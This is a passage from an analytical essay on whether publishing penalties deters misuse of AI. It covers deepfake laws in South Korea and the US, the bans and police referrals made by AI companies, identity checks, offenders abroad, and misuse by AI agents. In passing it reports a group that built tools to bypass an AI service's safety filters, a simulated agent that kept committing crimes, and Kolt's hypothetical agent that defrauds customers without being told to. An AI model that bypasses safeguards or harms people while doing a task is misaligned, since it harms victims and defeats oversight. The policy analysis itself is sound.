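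Asher Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten people in Australia who had made or shared sexual deepfakes, along with fifteen victims. Several of the ten accepted that deepfake abuse is harmful but excused their own part in it, saying that it was a joke or that the victim was to blame. Some had enjoyed their friends' praise for how realistic the images were.

Ten people are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it suggests that publicity can fail even when people know the law. A boy can read that sexual deepfakes are a crime, agree that they should be, and not connect this with the picture he made to amuse his friends. If so, a lesson that describes that kind of picture should work better than one about "digital sex crimes".

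### The Take It Down Act

The United States passed its own law in May 2025. The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether they are real or made with AI. CyberScoop's *U.S. Sentencing Commission seeks input on criminal penalties for deepfakes* gives the maximum terms for deepfakes:

| Act | Adult victim | Victim under 18 |
|---|---|---|
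| Publishing a deepfake | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish one | 18 months | 30 months |

These terms are much shorter than the Korean ones and far below the 20 years for wire fraud. The Act also does not cover making or viewing, so an American boy who keeps the picture on his phone commits no offence under it, although other laws may cover him. Keeping it would be an offence in South Korea. A teenager who learns the law from social media could easily pick up the wrong country's rule.

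The Act also requires websites to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. This duty took effect in May 2026 and can limit the harm whether or not it deters anyone.

In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed guidelines for the new offences and asked whether judges should treat them like harassment, blackmail or sending obscene material to minors. The amendments it sent to Congress the following April took effect only on 1 November 2026, according to its *Federal Register Notice* (2026). For almost a year and a half after the Act became law, a notice could have stated the maximum sentence accurately, but even a specialist would have struggled to predict the likely one. The federal penalty would hardly have mattered to schoolboys anyway, since federal prosecutors rarely charge juveniles.

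### A crime, a visit from the police, or seven years?

A campaign aimed at teenagers has room for one or perhaps two messages. These could be that making sexual deepfakes is a crime, that the police identify the people who make them, or that the maximum sentence is seven years.

The best reason to tell pupils that sexual deepfakes are a crime is that Korean law on private use has changed. A pupil who learned the old rule, or assumed that looking at something can't be illegal, needs to hear that viewing a sexual deepfake is now a crime. The message costs little to send and is true for everyone, though a boy of 13 would face a juvenile court. It can work through conscience as well as fear, since a boy who thinks of the picture as a prank learns that his society considers it a sex crime. But most pupils already accept that it is a crime, and in May 2026, after almost two years of such messages,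 a high-school pupil allegedly made and shared deepfakes of three classmates. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026) reports that his school's violence committee ordered him to change schools.

Telling pupils that the police identify offenders looks more promising, because many offenders apparently believe they won't be caught. The message is also largely true in South Korea, where police solved about three quarters of the online sex crimes they recorded in the latest crackdown. They arrested a man in his twenties who had advertised on social media that he would turn photos of acquaintances into sexual deepfakes, and then arrested 112 of his customers. A boy who has just sent such a seller a photo of a classmate would find those arrests more alarming than any maximum sentence.

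Telling the whole truth would have weakened the police's threat, since they solve only the cases they know about. Jung reports that foreign platforms answered just 58% of their requests for data. But if a boy makes a deepfake of a classmate and shows it to his friends, a dozen people can identify him, whatever Telegram does.

Some users don't seem to worry about being identified. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,041 public conversations on the social network X in which people asked Grok, its built-in chatbot, for images. In 1,469 of them, or about 3%, a user asked for a sexualised image of someone else and got it. Anyone who feared the police would presumably have asked in private. These users may have thought that false names protected them or that the images were legal. Some of the images may well have been legal, since a picture of a woman in a skimpy costume isn't necessarily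 explicit enough to break the law. A warning from Grok just before the image appeared could have corrected either belief. A similar warning at that point turned people away from a decoy pornography site.

The maximum prison sentence is the weakest of the three messages. It does not apply to the youngest offenders, most of the others are unlikely to receive it, and it means little to a boy who thinks he is playing a prank. "Up to seven years in prison" may still show even someone who will never be jailed that adults take the matter seriously. Having to change schools is a far smaller punishment, but a 15-year-old can imagine it, it would start within weeks, and everyone he knows would hear why.

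## Account bans and police referrals by AI companies

A court usually hears about AI misuse months after it happened, if at all. The company that runs the AI can detect misuse during the conversation and warn the user or close the account without proving anything to a jury. A ban is therefore the kind of quick and fairly certain punishment that Beccaria favoured, though a very mild one, and the company can threaten it on the screen where the user is typing.

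### What the companies tell users in advance

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users of its chatbot Claude to create content for scams or to impersonate real people to mislead others. If the company suspects a violation, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". Anthropic's help page *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* adds that repeated violations can lead to a ban. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get warnings when violations across their whole account pass certain thresholds, which the page doesn't specify.

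The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, bans fraud, scams, and the use of someone's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose access "or experience other penalties". A separate document, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), lists the possible measures and says the choice depends partly on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension", and says further violations may lead to permanent deactivation.

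Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which sets the rules for its AI products, prohibits fraud but names no penalty. The penalties are on a help page with almost the same title, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists them more clearly for developers, starting with an email and escalating to usage limits, temporary suspension and permanent closure.

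| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Possible | Possible | Notice in the product or by email |
| Grounds for a ban | Repeated violations, among others | Depends on severity and past violations | Repeated or serious violations |
| What the user loses | Anthropic's products | OpenAI's products, possibly on all his accounts | AI products, and possibly his whole Google account |
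| Appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports to authorities | Child sexual abuse | Child sexual abuse, and imminent and credible risks to other people | No mention on the enforcement pages |

None of the three companies states in these policies how many violations lead to a ban or how long a suspension lasts. A user can work out the range of penalties but not the likely one, like someone who reads that wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. The sections on fraud, which would cover a voice-cloning scam, do not mention the police. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's promise to notify the police concerns violence.

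A published list of escalating penalties also has to match what the company does. In February 2026 Google cut off some subscribers for connecting third-party AI tools to its services. Tech Digest's *Google restricts Gemini users over terms violations linked to third party tools* reports that users complained of getting no warning, and that some lost Gmail too. Google's list doesn't promise that the steps will be taken in order, but anyone who had read it would have expected an email first.

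### How many bans, and how many referrals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, which the January 2026 edition covers.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
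| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3% | 11% |

These totals cover every kind of breach, including signing up from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, so they don't show how many fraudsters lost their accounts. A fraudster who reads that a company has banned 11.4 million accounts may well overestimate his risk, which would help deter him.

Wrongful bans weaken deterrence, because penalties deter a person only to the extent that misusing the product leaves him worse off than using it honestly. If a fraudster has a 10% chance of a ban and an honest user has a 1% chance, fraud raises the risk by only nine percentage points. The 42,000 overturned bans are a tiny share of the total, so this problem is probably small at present, although many people who are wrongly banned may never appeal.

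Referrals to the police are much rarer than bans. OpenAI announced in October that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or about one per million users at most, given its hundreds of millions of users. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison, but it will start publishing the number regularly in early 2027, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't break the number down either, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the referrals concerned fraud.

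Child sexual abuse is the exception, because American law requires companies to report it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records that the company sent 126,597 reports in the first half of the year to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic sent 15,079. One user can account for many reports, but someone who uploads this material runs a far higher risk of being reported than someone who drafts scam messages.

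Anthropic has also gone to the police over threats. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks, one after a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. He notes that Anthropic had not published a threshold for either referral.

Investigators can also request a user's data. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of conversations or other material, and 28 emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two content requests, covering eight accounts. These numbers may grow as detectives get used to requesting this data, but for now a fraudster would be right to think the police are unlikely to read his chats.

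### The people behind the accounts

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of scammers who were probably working in Poipet, Cambodia. IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026) reports that WhatsApp supplied the first lead. The scammers had used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to victims and draft notices to their own staff. They won people's trust and talked them into fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Some victims apparently lost thousands of dollars.

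OpenAI closed the accounts used in the scam, blocked new registrations and shared information with other companies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. IT之家's report mentions no arrests, and the only penalty it describes for the people behind the scam is losing access to ChatGPT.

Some of the group's members may not have been free to stop. OpenAI found that the group had also generated material about human trafficking and forced crime, which fits many public reports about Cambodian scam centres. A warning from ChatGPT won't change the behaviour of someone whose captors make him send the messages, and the boss who could end the operation may never see the warning.

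Other offenders use other people's accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to leak it. During several break-ins, they stole the digital keys that the victims used to pay for AI services, and they used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When that account was closed, they lost only a stolen key. One operator ran a shop for stolen payment-card data at a web address imitating the French national police, which doesn't suggest much fear of the police.

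Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company bans the accounts involved in the misuse it investigates. In the ShinyHunters cases, it also shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. Anthropic addresses the report to other developers, governments and civil society, much as Sarkozy addressed voters rather than criminals, though it could frighten criminals who read it.

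A justified ban can still fail to prevent serious harm. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in Canada for violating its policy. Its staff considered telling the police but saw no credible and imminent plan. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI's vice-president O'Leary (2026) acknowledged that the company found a second account only after the police released the attacker's name. She wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria and would now report such a case to the police.

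A referral can change far more than a ban can. In spring 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, and the police arrested him that month. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述"杀害前女友"计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he faced up to 25 years in prison, pleaded guilty in August and got eight years' probation. The referral may have saved the woman's life by bringing in the police, but there is no sign that the possibility of a referral had deterred him. OpenAI had published its account of when it contacts the police on 28 April, but a man in his state of mind is unlikely to have read it.

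### Lawsuits against misusers

A company can also sue people who misuse its AI. In December 2024 Microsoft filed a civil suit in Virginia against ten unnamed people, part of a group it calls Storm-2139, who had used stolen customer keys to get into its AI service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how some members built tools to get round the safety filters, others sold access to the tools, and customers used them to make images, including sexual images of celebrities.

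The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft wanted the suit to deter others, and it alarmed the group. Members speculated about which of them Microsoft had identified, and some wrote to its lawyers blaming other members. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. A civil suit can't send anyone to prison, so the alarm fits Nagin's view that exposure is a large part of what people fear. But the members already knew that a powerful company was pursuing them. It would be hard to collect damages from a programmer in Iran, and Microsoft gave no evidence that anyone outside the group changed their behaviour.

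In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, a group of apps that turn photos of people into fake nudes, to stop it from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms. Like most of the booter cases, this suit and Microsoft's mainly targeted suppliers, not users such as a boy who tries one of these apps once.

### Warnings on Twitter and rules on Reddit

Social media companies have used warnings and bans for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have run experiments on their platforms. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2023) tested whether the threat of losing an account reduces hate speech on Twitter. In July 2020 they collected more than 600,000 tweets containing hateful language and looked for users who followed someone Twitter had just suspended. They found about 4,300 and randomly divided them into seven groups, one of which got no message.

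The other six groups each got a different warning. Every warning first told the user that an account he followed had been suspended, probably for hateful language. Some then stressed what he could lose, such as his posts and followers, while others were more respectful and acknowledged his right to express himself. The warnings reduced the share of tweets with hateful language by up to 10% over the next week, and the most respectful warnings reduced it by perhaps 15–20%. A 10% reduction would take someone from 20 tweets with hateful language in every 100 to 18. The effect faded within a month.

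This effect is small, but the warnings came from strangers with fewer than 100 followers and no power to suspend anyone. A warning from the company should be more believable, and the company could repeat it after each violation. The users also responded to a penalty that someone they knew of had just received, which is encouraging because the former accomplices in Philippe's French study did not.

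However, a Twitter user has more to lose from a ban than someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages. The Twitter user may have spent years gaining followers and can't move them to a new account, while the scammer loses some old conversations. Google's threat to close a user's whole account is the closest equivalent to losing followers, because the user could lose his email and photos, but a careful fraudster would open a separate account for fraud.

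J. Nathan Matias (2019), in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, studied a milder measure on a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers and strict rules that newcomers often broke. In 2,190 discussions, he randomised whether a notice of the rules appeared at the top. The notice listed the kinds of comment that moderators would remove, such as jokes and abuse. It raised the share of newcomers who followed the rules by more than eight percentage points.

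The notice also increased the number of newcomers taking part by 70% on average, presumably because some people felt safer joining in. As a result, moderators can have more to remove even though a smaller share of newcomers break the rules. Suppose 100 newcomers would have commented without the notice and half would have broken the rules. With it, 170 comment and 42% break the rules, which makes 71 offenders instead of 50.

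Most of the newcomers in Matias's study didn't know the rules, and the worst penalty in the notice was the removal of a comment. His result therefore applies best to AI users who don't know the rules either, such as some of the teenagers who ask an image generator to undress a classmate. They could learn the rules from a notice beside the upload button. The Twitter experiment is more relevant to voice-cloning fraudsters, and it suggests that the effect would be small and that a company would have to keep renewing it.

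AI companies already warn users, so they could test whether mentioning penalties deters misuse by varying the wording at random. One version could mention a ban and another the police, and the company could count how many people in each group make another forbidden request within a month. The main difficulty is that a user who stops using their account may have given up, opened a new account or gone to a competitor, and only a new account leaves traces that the company could look for.

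### Should the company publish its ladder?

A clear scale of escalating penalties is fairer to users, who rely on these products for their work and should know what will lose them access and how to appeal. Unlike a legislature, a company can also show a user the next penalty when he makes the request, much as the decoy pornography site did.

The main danger of publishing a ladder of penalties is that it can reveal how much misuse a company tolerates. Suppose a company bans users after the third violation it detects, and detects one forbidden request in four. A fraudster who knows both figures can expect to make about 12 forbidden requests before he loses the account. If he believed the first detected violation would get him banned, he would expect to make only four. OpenAI describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension", from which he can infer that his first detected offence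 may bring no penalty.

The problem is clearest for the worst requests. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) states that ChatGPT may warn people who ask for child sexual abuse material, suspend them temporarily, or remove them permanently if they persist. Someone who read only this could conclude that a first attempt carries almost no penalty. But OpenAI also reports apparent abuse material to the national centre, which is the most frightening part of its response and should come first in any message to such a user.

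A company can avoid most of this by publishing its penalties but not its detection methods. It could announce that a plain attempt at fraud leads to an immediate ban, and reserve warnings for requests that might be innocent. It does not need to disclose how many suspicious messages trigger a review. Anthropic's unstated thresholds for developers are therefore defensible, although its list of penalties, which ranges from a warning to termination, is vaguer than necessary.

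The warning's wording would need care, because most people who trigger it are probably harmless. Anthropic says that triggering one of its automatic blocks doesn't in itself mean a user has broken the rules. A novelist who asks how a grandparent scam works shouldn't get a message accusing him of a crime. A neutral message could state that using a cloned voice to get money is fraud, that the company closes accounts used for it, and that it keeps records the police can request. Companies do keep such records, which few users have probably thought about. Google, for example, keeps what developers' software sends to its Gemini models, and the replies, for 55 days to detect violations.

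### Identity checks

A clearer scale of penalties won't help much if the harshest one is mild, because even a certain penalty deters only if it is unpleasant. Suppose a fraudster earns $2,000 a week with a chatbot's help, and a ban costs him a $20 subscription and a few hours' work worth $200. Even if the company catches and bans him every week, he still makes $1,780.

All three companies could make bans a harsher penalty by keeping banned users from returning. Anthropic forbids users to get around a ban with another account, but someone who has just tried to commit fraud is unlikely to obey that rule. OpenAI looks for new accounts opened by people it has banned, and promised after Tumbler Ridge to get better at finding them.

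Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggest that developers could borrow the "Know Your Customer" checks that banks use to verify who their clients are, and then compare their users with lists of known scammers. They also propose making AI-generated text traceable to the user if the police have a warrant, and expect this to discourage further attempts at misuse. OpenAI introduced a similar identity check in April 2025, when it began to ask organisations for a government ID before they could use some of its models through its developer interface. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned customer couldn't immediately sign up again with the same ID.

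Identity checks could deter in two ways. They make a new account harder to get, and they let the company, and therefore the police, find out who typed the request. The second is probably more important, because it can raise a fraudster's estimate of his chance of punishment without any change in the law. But he has to remember that he showed his passport, so the company should remind him of this when it warns him.

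Criminals can get around identity checks by using invented identities or other people's. The Poipet scammers routinely invented identities as part of their work, and the Storm-2139 group got in with keys belonging to paying customers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) count validating this kind of customer information among the problems that have no purely technical solution. Checks would probably stop impulsive beginners more often than professionals, which may be good enough if lawmakers most hope to deter beginners.

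South Korea's experience with identity checks is discouraging. To reduce abuse, the government required large websites from 2007 to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because illegal posts hadn't fallen meaningfully and users had moved to foreign sites. Comments on a news site differ from fraud, and many commenters may not have thought they were doing anything wrong. Still, the rule identified millions of users without much visible effect on their behavior.

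Checking every user's identity would also burden legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell warn that restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. A woman who wants to ask a chatbot about leaving a violent husband has good reasons not to show her passport first. A database of passports would also attract thieves.

It seems more sensible for voice-cloning companies to require identification only from customers who want to imitate a real person's voice. Anthropic runs similar verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which people can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. The check would take a podcaster a few minutes. A phone scammer would have to give his real name, use a stolen identity or find an open-weight model that can be used without identification.

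## Where AI misuse differs from the crimes that were studied

The deterrence studies mostly covered burglars, released prisoners and teenagers buying cyber-attacks. Someone who misuses AI may be harder to catch, live in another country or leave the work to software. Some of these differences make publishing the penalty more useful, and others less.

### How often online offenders face charges

In the year to March 2025, official statistics for England and Wales included 1,225,778 frauds, and the police brought charges for 5,530, or about one in every 220, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. For computer misuse, such as hacking, they brought 61 charges for 55,576 recorded offences, or about one for every 900. By comparison, about one residential burglary in 21 led to a charge.

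The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports charge rates of 10.5% for robbery and 9.1% for theft. It has no new figures for fraud, because the police were replacing the national reporting system.

The fraud rate is approximate because some of the charges relate to frauds from earlier years and some agencies that investigate fraud don't report their results. Industry bodies, not victims, reported about three quarters of the frauds. But even if every charge had come from the 299,046 frauds reported to the national centre, only 1.8% of those frauds would have led to a charge.

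In earlier examples, the man with the cloned voice had a 2% chance of punishment. At that chance, learning that the sentence is five years rather than one adds 29 days to his expected punishment. If his real chance is 0.45%, it adds less than 7 days.

He runs that risk with every fraud, however. If he commits 100 frauds and each carries a separate 0.45% chance of a charge, he has a 36% chance of being charged at least once. But a single investigation can cover hundreds of frauds. If the police catch very few people and charge each of them with all their frauds, his overall chance could be as low as 0.45%.

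American figures suggest a similar gap. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records almost 3,000 complaints about online crime a day, while TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* describes the enforcement record as "thin". More than 22,000 of the complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all complaints. If AI makes fraud more profitable, the penalty has to outweigh a larger gain, though victims may just be more likely to mention AI when they have lost a lot.

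### Records of what the user typed

A hosted model runs on the AI company's computers, so the company can record what each user asked for. Nobody keeps a comparable record of a burglar's plans. A notice that mentions these records gives a user some reason to think he could be caught, which strengthens the case for publishing the penalties.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without the developer seeing how they use it. A voice-cloning fraud committed with such a model still involves a phone call, a victim and a bank transfer, all of which the police can investigate. But if a boy makes a sexual deepfake on his own computer and never shows it to anyone, the police will probably never learn that it exists.

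Warning users about a company's records could push the more careful offenders towards open-weight models. This is a guess, but many booter customers tried another site after seeing a police notice.

### Offenders in other countries

German police identified a suspect in 31.4% of the 126,034 cybercrimes they recorded as domestic in 2025, but in only 2.0% of the 207,888 they recorded as foreign. These figures come from *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime*, the annual report of Germany's federal criminal police (BKA). The comparison exaggerates the effect of borders, because the foreign total includes every case in which the police don't know where the offender was. Those cases are the great majority of the total and are almost certain to stay unsolved. Overall, the police identified a suspect in about 13% of cases, and a suspect abroad may still never face a German court.

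Action by the authorities can even provoke offenders who feel safe. In July 2025, after criminal proceedings against NoName057(16), a group of politically motivated hackers, the group quickly launched more attacks on German targets than the BKA had ever seen from it. The attacks did little damage.

According to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*, the BKA supplements prosecution by seizing criminals' money, disabling their servers, and naming them publicly to ruin their reputation among other criminals. These measures can hurt people whom German courts can't imprison, so a warning to foreign offenders might work better if it mentioned these measures instead of a prison sentence.

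Shutting down criminal groups doesn't necessarily reduce crime. In 2025 the police shut down two groups that used ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. Other groups mostly took their place, and victims reported 10% more ransomware attacks than the year before.

### When a state is behind the crime

Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that the FBI held North Korea responsible. If the FBI is right, American prison sentences had little chance of preventing the theft, because the hackers worked for the government best placed to arrest them.

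Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the Secret Service worked with cryptocurrency companies to freeze some of the money stolen from Binance, and that the FBI published the addresses where the hackers kept it so that companies could block those addresses. Security experts estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen, leaving the thieves with more than $3 billion. The FBI had already blamed the same group, TraderTraitor, for stealing $1.4 billion from another exchange in 2025, so public exposure evidently didn't deter it.

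Greig quotes a researcher who says the group quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, who then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. The launderers work for profit and have no state mission, so a penalty might deter them even if it doesn't deter the hackers. A cryptocurrency-tracing firm thinks ordinary automation moved the money, rather than an AI agent. But a state that used AI for such a theft would be just as hard to punish.

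A government can threaten the other state instead, for example with economic sanctions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends a strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems, with a detailed, mostly classified internal version and a public version that is "concise and deliberately less specific".

Gekker and colleagues' main reason is flexibility. If the US government announces exactly which sanctions would follow the theft of an AI model, and a theft then happens during a military crisis, the government must either impose those sanctions and risk making the crisis worse, or back down and make its next threat less believable. They add that the government may know who was responsible without being able to prove it in public. Naming the systems it would defend could also show rivals which ones are valuable and vulnerable.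 They still want rivals to know roughly where the red lines are.

Most of these reasons don't apply to criminal penalties. A judge can adjust the sentence to the case within a published range, and imprisoning a fraudster doesn't risk starting a war. So the advice doesn't justify leaving citizens unsure what sentences they could face. It also rests on expert judgement and concerns attacks on AI systems rather than crimes committed with them.

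### Fraud as a business

A burglar who needs money tonight may not think about his sentence, but the manager of a fraud business has months to plan and can pay a lawyer. If the manager weighs the risks carefully, knowing the sentence could matter more to him than it did to the burglars who were studied.

Ransomware groups seem to adjust to changes in their income. The BKA reports that 7% of German victims said they had paid in 2025, down from 9%, while the average payment rose by 65% to about $456,000. It argues that because fewer victims pay, the groups have to attack more often and demand more to keep up their profits. Groups that adjust in this way might also respond to penalties, but this is weak evidence that the threat of prison would deter them, because the identity thieves whom Copes and Vieraitis interviewed also planned their crimes, and most had given little thought to getting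 caught.

Someone who calculates carefully can also decide that a crime is worth the risk. Suppose a manager could earn an extra $200,000 a year by using cloned voices, but doing so would add two years to his sentence if he were convicted. If he puts his chance of conviction at 5%, the expected extra time in prison is about 37 days. Many managers would accept that, and one who had read the Home Office's figures might put his chance of conviction below 5%.

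Some of the people who carry out the frauds are captives, as members of the Poipet group may have been, and a published penalty won't deter them. It can deter only the people who run the scam centres, and only if they expect to be arrested.

### Asking a chatbot about the sentence

A would-be misuser can now ask a chatbot what sentence he would get. The likely sentence is hard to work out by hand, but if he described his fraud as a hypothetical case, a good chatbot could apply the sentencing guidelines to it in seconds.

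It is only a conjecture that anyone asks a chatbot about the penalty before committing a crime. People who don't expect to be caught have little reason to ask, and asking a hosted chatbot leaves a record. If people do ask, governments have less need to advertise penalties and more reason to publish typical sentences where chatbots can find them. Otherwise, a chatbot may give only the statutory maximum.

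A misuser who asks a chatbot what sentence he faces could also ask how likely he is to be caught. Suppose it tells him that he would probably get two and a half years, the American estimate for defrauding a grandmother of $300,000, and that about one fraud in 220 leads to a charge, as in England and Wales. His expected punishment is then about 4 days in prison. If he had assumed a one-year sentence and a 2% chance of being charged, which works out to about 7 days, the chatbot's answer would reassure him.

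### When an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. A fraudster could tell one to phone 1,000 grandparents and leave it to work unattended. The Tennessee burglars often turned back when something alarmed them, but a fraudster whose agent makes the calls has few occasions to change his mind. To deter him, the threat of punishment has to reach him before he gives the instruction.

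Punishing the AI agent itself probably wouldn't help. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tried penalties in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In one study, any victim or witness could report a crime, and the simulation penalised the offender if the report was proven. In five of the ten runs, a record of every action supplied the proof. In the other five, reports often failed for lack of proof, as many reports to real police do.

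After 49 of the 57 penalties, the same agent offended again, typically within an hour of simulated time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the penalties and committed 86% of the crimes. It was instructed to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict.

The other nine agents committed 11 crimes in the runs with a complete record and 28 in the rest. But agents in the runs with a complete record had also read that "a reported crime is always proven", so Hyland-Wood and colleagues can't tell whether the proof or the announcement caused the difference.

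The penalties were also too small to deter an agent that weighed gains against losses. An offender gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven, but the agents reported only about a third of the crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected loss would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. By Becker's formula, a rational human would have kept offending too. The study also used only one model and tested a record system that its authors had designed.

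Anchor's instructions seem to have mattered more than its penalties. For AI misuse, that means the law has to deter the person who writes the instructions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that courts and liability rules still apply to the organisations that run agents.

However, the person giving the instructions may not have chosen to commit a crime. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. If the agent defrauds customers without being told to, a longer sentence for AI fraud could not have deterred the user, because he never decided to commit fraud. Making him liable for what his agent does might at least persuade him to set limits on it.

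### When one success is too many

A penalty that prevents a tenth of all frauds is well worth having, but for some kinds of AI misuse, a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose ten people a year try to use AI to make a weapon that could kill millions, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If a penalty deterred two of the ten, about the same proportion as in the Californian study, that chance would fall only to 57%. If safeguards instead cut each person's chance of success to 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall to about 10%.

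Someone planning mass murder already faces the heaviest sentence the law allows and may expect to die in the attack, so publishing a new penalty would deter him very little further. The main safeguard therefore has to stop the attempt, for example by making models refuse to help or by controlling dangerous materials. In the simulated town, too, crime stopped completely only when the software blocked crimes before they took effect.

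Penalties may still deter people who help without sharing the attacker's aims, such as a supplier who sells materials without checking the buyer. He has a business to lose and needs to know the rules.

Here is how each difference affects the case for publishing penalties:

| Feature | How AI misuse differs | Case for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Charge rates | Far lower for online crime than for burglary | Weaker |
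| Hosted models | The company can keep records of requests | Stronger, if the notice mentions the records |
| Open-weight models | The developer has no records | Weaker |
| Offenders abroad | The publishing state often can't arrest them | Weaker |
| State-backed offenders | Their own government protects them | Weaker; unspecific threats against the state may work better |
| Fraud businesses | Managers have time to weigh the costs | Stronger, unless they think arrest very unlikely |
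| Captive workers | They can't safely refuse | No effect on the workers |
| Chatbots | They can estimate the sentence and the risk | Unclear, because the use is conjectural |
| AI agents | The user may decide once and never see the victim | Weaker, unless the warning comes before the instruction |
| Catastrophic misuse | One success is too many | Weaker; prevention has to come first |
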